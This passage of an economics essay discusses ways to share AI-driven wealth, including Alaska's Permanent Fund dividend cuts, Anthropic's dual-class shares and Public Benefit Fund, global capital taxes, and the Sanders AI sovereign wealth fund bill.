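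A kill switch that lets people shut down machines they own resembles a rent strike, but using it would cost the owner more. An Irish tenant who refused to pay £10 in rent still had the £10. An owner who shuts down a machine loses the income from it, and may have nothing else to live on. One idle machine would hardly matter, so owners would have to act together. Even then, the threat might fail if robots could quickly build replacements. Hackers might also use the switches to shut down machines that a hospital or a power grid needed.

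### Alaska's Permanent Fund

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a sovereign wealth fund since 1982. Voters created the fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution to save some of Alaska's oil money. It began with $734,000 and was worth $86.3 billion at the end of 2025, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, which manages it.

A formula in state law takes 21 percent of the fund's net income over the past five years and assigns half of that to dividends. If the fund had earned $20 billion over those years, 21 percent would be $4.2 billion, and half of that, $2.1 billion, would go to dividends. With 600,000 eligible residents, each would receive $3,500.

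The state followed the formula until 2016, when it was short of money and the governor vetoed almost half of the dividend. A state senator and two former senators sued and lost in the Alaska Supreme Court in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The judges held that the fund's income was "subject to normal appropriation and veto budgetary processes", as the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* reports. Residents therefore could not enforce the formula, even though it was the law. The formula is still in state law, but legislators do not have to follow it (Brooks, 2025, *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*).

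For 2024, the governor proposed a dividend of about $3,500 under the formula. Lawmakers rejected this because it would have left the state with a deficit of about $1 billion. They used a quarter of that year's transfer from the fund for dividends and the rest for public services. Residents received $1,702, including an energy rebate, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024).

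In 2025, eligible Alaskans each received a Permanent Fund dividend of $1,000 instead of the roughly $3,800 that Newsday says the formula would have produced. For a family of four, the difference was about $11,200. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) lists the 2026 payment as $1,200, including $200 toward energy costs.

In return for smaller dividends, Alaskans have no state income tax, and the fund now pays for more than half of the state's operations in an ordinary year. But cutting a dividend that is the same for everyone takes a much larger share of a poor family's income than of a rich family's, and an income tax would have spread the cost differently.

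Alaska's constitution protects the money saved in the fund but lets the legislature spend the earnings. So residents have a strong guarantee that the fund will survive, but a weak one that they will get a dividend. Elections give residents some protection. Brooks reports that since 2020 lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years. The dividend cuts happened because schools and other services needed the same money, not because Alaskans' labor had lost its value. Those services would probably need the money after AGI too.

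### Shares that come without control

Universal basic capital would avoid this yearly argument by giving the shares to individuals. How much control they got would depend on the kind of share. When the AI company Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it created several classes with very different rights. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the main ones:

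| Class | Who holds it | Share in profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | Yes | 49.9 percent of the general vote, split among all Class A shares |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which has the only share | No | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
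| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | No | Elects a majority of the board |

The trust is a separate body whose trustees choose their own successors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), it elects four of the seven directors, and shareholders elect the other three in the general vote. Even if the American public owned every Class A share, the founders could outvote it. The filing warns that holders of these shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

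The founders' control has some limits. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. Their control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who responded to Trammell and Patel, thinks the founders and employees together could overrule the trust until then (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), and he expects the trust to run the company afterward.

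This structure could stop investors from pushing the company to take more risks for profit, but it would also stop a public that owned the shares from pushing for more caution.

Shares without control can still be valuable. Class A holders get the same profit per share as the founders and can sell whenever they like. They also see audited accounts, unlike the villagers at Buol in Indonesia, who received a plantation dividend they could not check or influence. Google and Amazon own large stakes in Anthropic with no general vote. But Zinner points out that Anthropic's suppliers also have contracts that set out when they must provide money and what happens if Anthropic does not pay its rent. A family with a few shares would have no such contract.

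Many other companies limit shareholders' votes. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. A government that gave everyone an index fund would therefore be giving them many weak votes. Trammell and Ho suggest that small shareholders could instead have a veto over certain changes to company policy. A veto over changes to dividend rules would protect people who lived on dividends.

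### Taxing capital that can move abroad

Each of these plans needs a source of money or shares. Trammell and Patel favor a global tax on capital with higher rates for richer people, which the economist Thomas Piketty proposed in 2013. They argue that a flat tax with the revenue shared equally would not stop ownership from becoming more concentrated, because rich people tend to save more and get better returns.

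They accept that the tax would slow growth, probably by more than it would today. When machines can do all the work, building more of them is enough to raise output, so anything that discourages saving also reduces growth. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they hadn't spent because they died earlier than they had planned for. Taxing inheritances should therefore discourage saving less than other taxes on capital would.

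One country would have difficulty imposing the tax alone. Suppose investments earn 20 percent a year everywhere, and one country taxes this income at 50 percent while another taxes it at 10 percent. Investors keep a return of 10 percent in the first country and 18 percent in the second. Today, if they all invested in the second country, they would run short of workers and their returns would fall. Robots would remove this limit, so investment could keep moving until the first country had little left to tax. Some owners might put their machines in international waters or in space, where no country could easily tax them.

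Countries can sometimes force tax havens to cooperate. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. But Switzerland's economy was much smaller than America's. After full automation, a country that attracted enough capital might outgrow all the others combined, and the others could no longer threaten it. Trammell and Patel hope AI might help governments catch cheats and make agreements that are hard to break, but they are not confident it will.

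Land cannot move abroad, so a tax on it would avoid this problem. Spence and Paine both wanted to pay people from the value of land. But Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at only about 5 percent, or more if it includes urban land. If output were $80,000 per person, taxing away a 5 percent share would pay each person $4,000. If output rose to $800,000 and the share stayed the same, each person would get $40,000, which would be enough to live on in most places. The tax would still do little to reduce inequality, since the other 95 percent would go to owners of capital.

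A sovereign wealth fund also works fairly well when companies move, because its shares keep paying wherever the companies go. But it would receive nothing from new companies that investors started elsewhere unless it acquired shares in them.

### Proposals for sharing AI wealth in 2026

The most ambitious bill in the US Congress, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would create such a fund. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, introduced it in June 2026. It would give the public half of each large AI company through a one-time tax payable in stock. *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that the threshold is $200 million in annual sales and that the bill is unlikely to become law.

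*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes a fund managed by seven commissioners, who would use its votes to block company decisions they thought would harm the public. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list Congress provided, and the Senate would confirm them. The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year. On $7 trillion that is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each person in America. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* adds that some of this money could go to health care, education and housing, so the cash payment might be smaller.

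At that rate, the fund would have to be about 23 times larger to pay everyone $24,000 a year. Sanders's office points out that many analysts expect AI companies to keep growing rapidly. It also says that if their value fell, the companies would bear the loss, not the government. The government could not lose money on shares it had not paid for, but the fund and people's dividends would shrink along with share prices.

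Other plans would transfer much less. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5% of the company. According to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, officials had discussed putting shares in AI companies into a sovereign wealth fund or into "Trump Accounts", the investment accounts Congress created for children in 2025. Putting shares in these accounts would be a small step toward universal basic capital, but only for people young enough to have one. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that the White House had released no details as of July.

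In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) committed 5 percent of the company's shares to a Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent over a baseline. The fund could donate to charities or directly pay particular groups, such as workers who lose out because of AI.

Anthropic put 846.8 million shares into the fund, worth about $70 billion at the $83 offer price, or roughly $200 for each person in the United States. Spending 5 percent of that a year would provide about $10 per person. The fund could do much more for a smaller group. Nobody outside the company has a right to a payment. Because Anthropic owns the fund, it counts as philanthropy in Trammell and Ho's comparison, even though its assets are shares.

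### Would public ownership give the state too much power?

A government that owned half of the AI industry would receive profits from the companies it regulated, so it might hesitate to delay a dangerous product or let a new competitor into the market. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* suggests that AI companies may want the government as a shareholder as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises the possibility that OpenAI hoped to please President Trump or win government contracts.

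A large fund could also make a government less dependent on its people, as oil has done in some countries. Sanders's bill tries to limit this risk through the commission, but one party could control the presidency and both houses of Congress. Giving shares to individuals would spread power more widely, but millions of small shareholders would rarely coordinate their votes, while a single fund could use its votes effectively.

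If a government takes half of their shares, investors may also worry that it will do so again, and may put their money elsewhere. A one-time tax falls on investments people have already made, so it doesn't discourage new ones unless people expect the government to repeat it. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might also challenge the Sanders bill as unconstitutional. The government could avoid much of this trouble by buying shares at market prices, but half of the companies would cost taxpayers about $7 trillion.

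### Should governments wait?

The Congressional Research Service found no evidence, as of July 2026, that AI had caused widespread disruption to jobs. It also warned that share prices were historically high and that investment booms in new technologies have often ended in a crash. A government that bought AI shares now might pay far too much or pick companies that later lose out to competitors.

Waiting also carries risk. Trammell and Ho expect new technology to create more ways of sharing control over machines, but note that the politically feasible options may eventually start to shrink. Highland crofters won security of tenure only after most of the clearances, when many families had no croft left to protect. If AGI weakened voters or made AI owners much more powerful, it could be too late to start sharing ownership by the time mass unemployment appeared.

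A government could reduce both risks by passing a law now that would start payments later, for example if wages fell below a certain share of national income. It could also build up a broad fund gradually, so that the price it paid in any one year mattered less. Neither approach would be completely safe, since Alaska's formula was already law when the governor vetoed half of the dividend.

### People in countries without AI companies

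The Sanders bill would pay people in America, although AI could replace workers anywhere. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, partly because imported machines and methods made their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop when machines can run without workers. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with.

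Natural resources would help some countries, but they earn only a small share of world income, and foreigners own many of them, including about half of those in South Africa. Trammell and Patel think sharing wealth between countries would become even more valuable, but they call hoping for it "even more utopian" than hoping for a global capital tax.

A country such as Kenya could tax what AI companies earned from Kenyan customers, but customers without wages would not buy much. It could also start buying shares in foreign companies now, through a public fund or for its citizens directly. Kenyans would then have a claim on American companies without needing American voters to approve a yearly payment, though American courts and Congress could still decide whether to honor that claim. Countries with little money to invest could buy only a few shares, and much of the growth in AI may happen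 in private companies whose shares they cannot buy.
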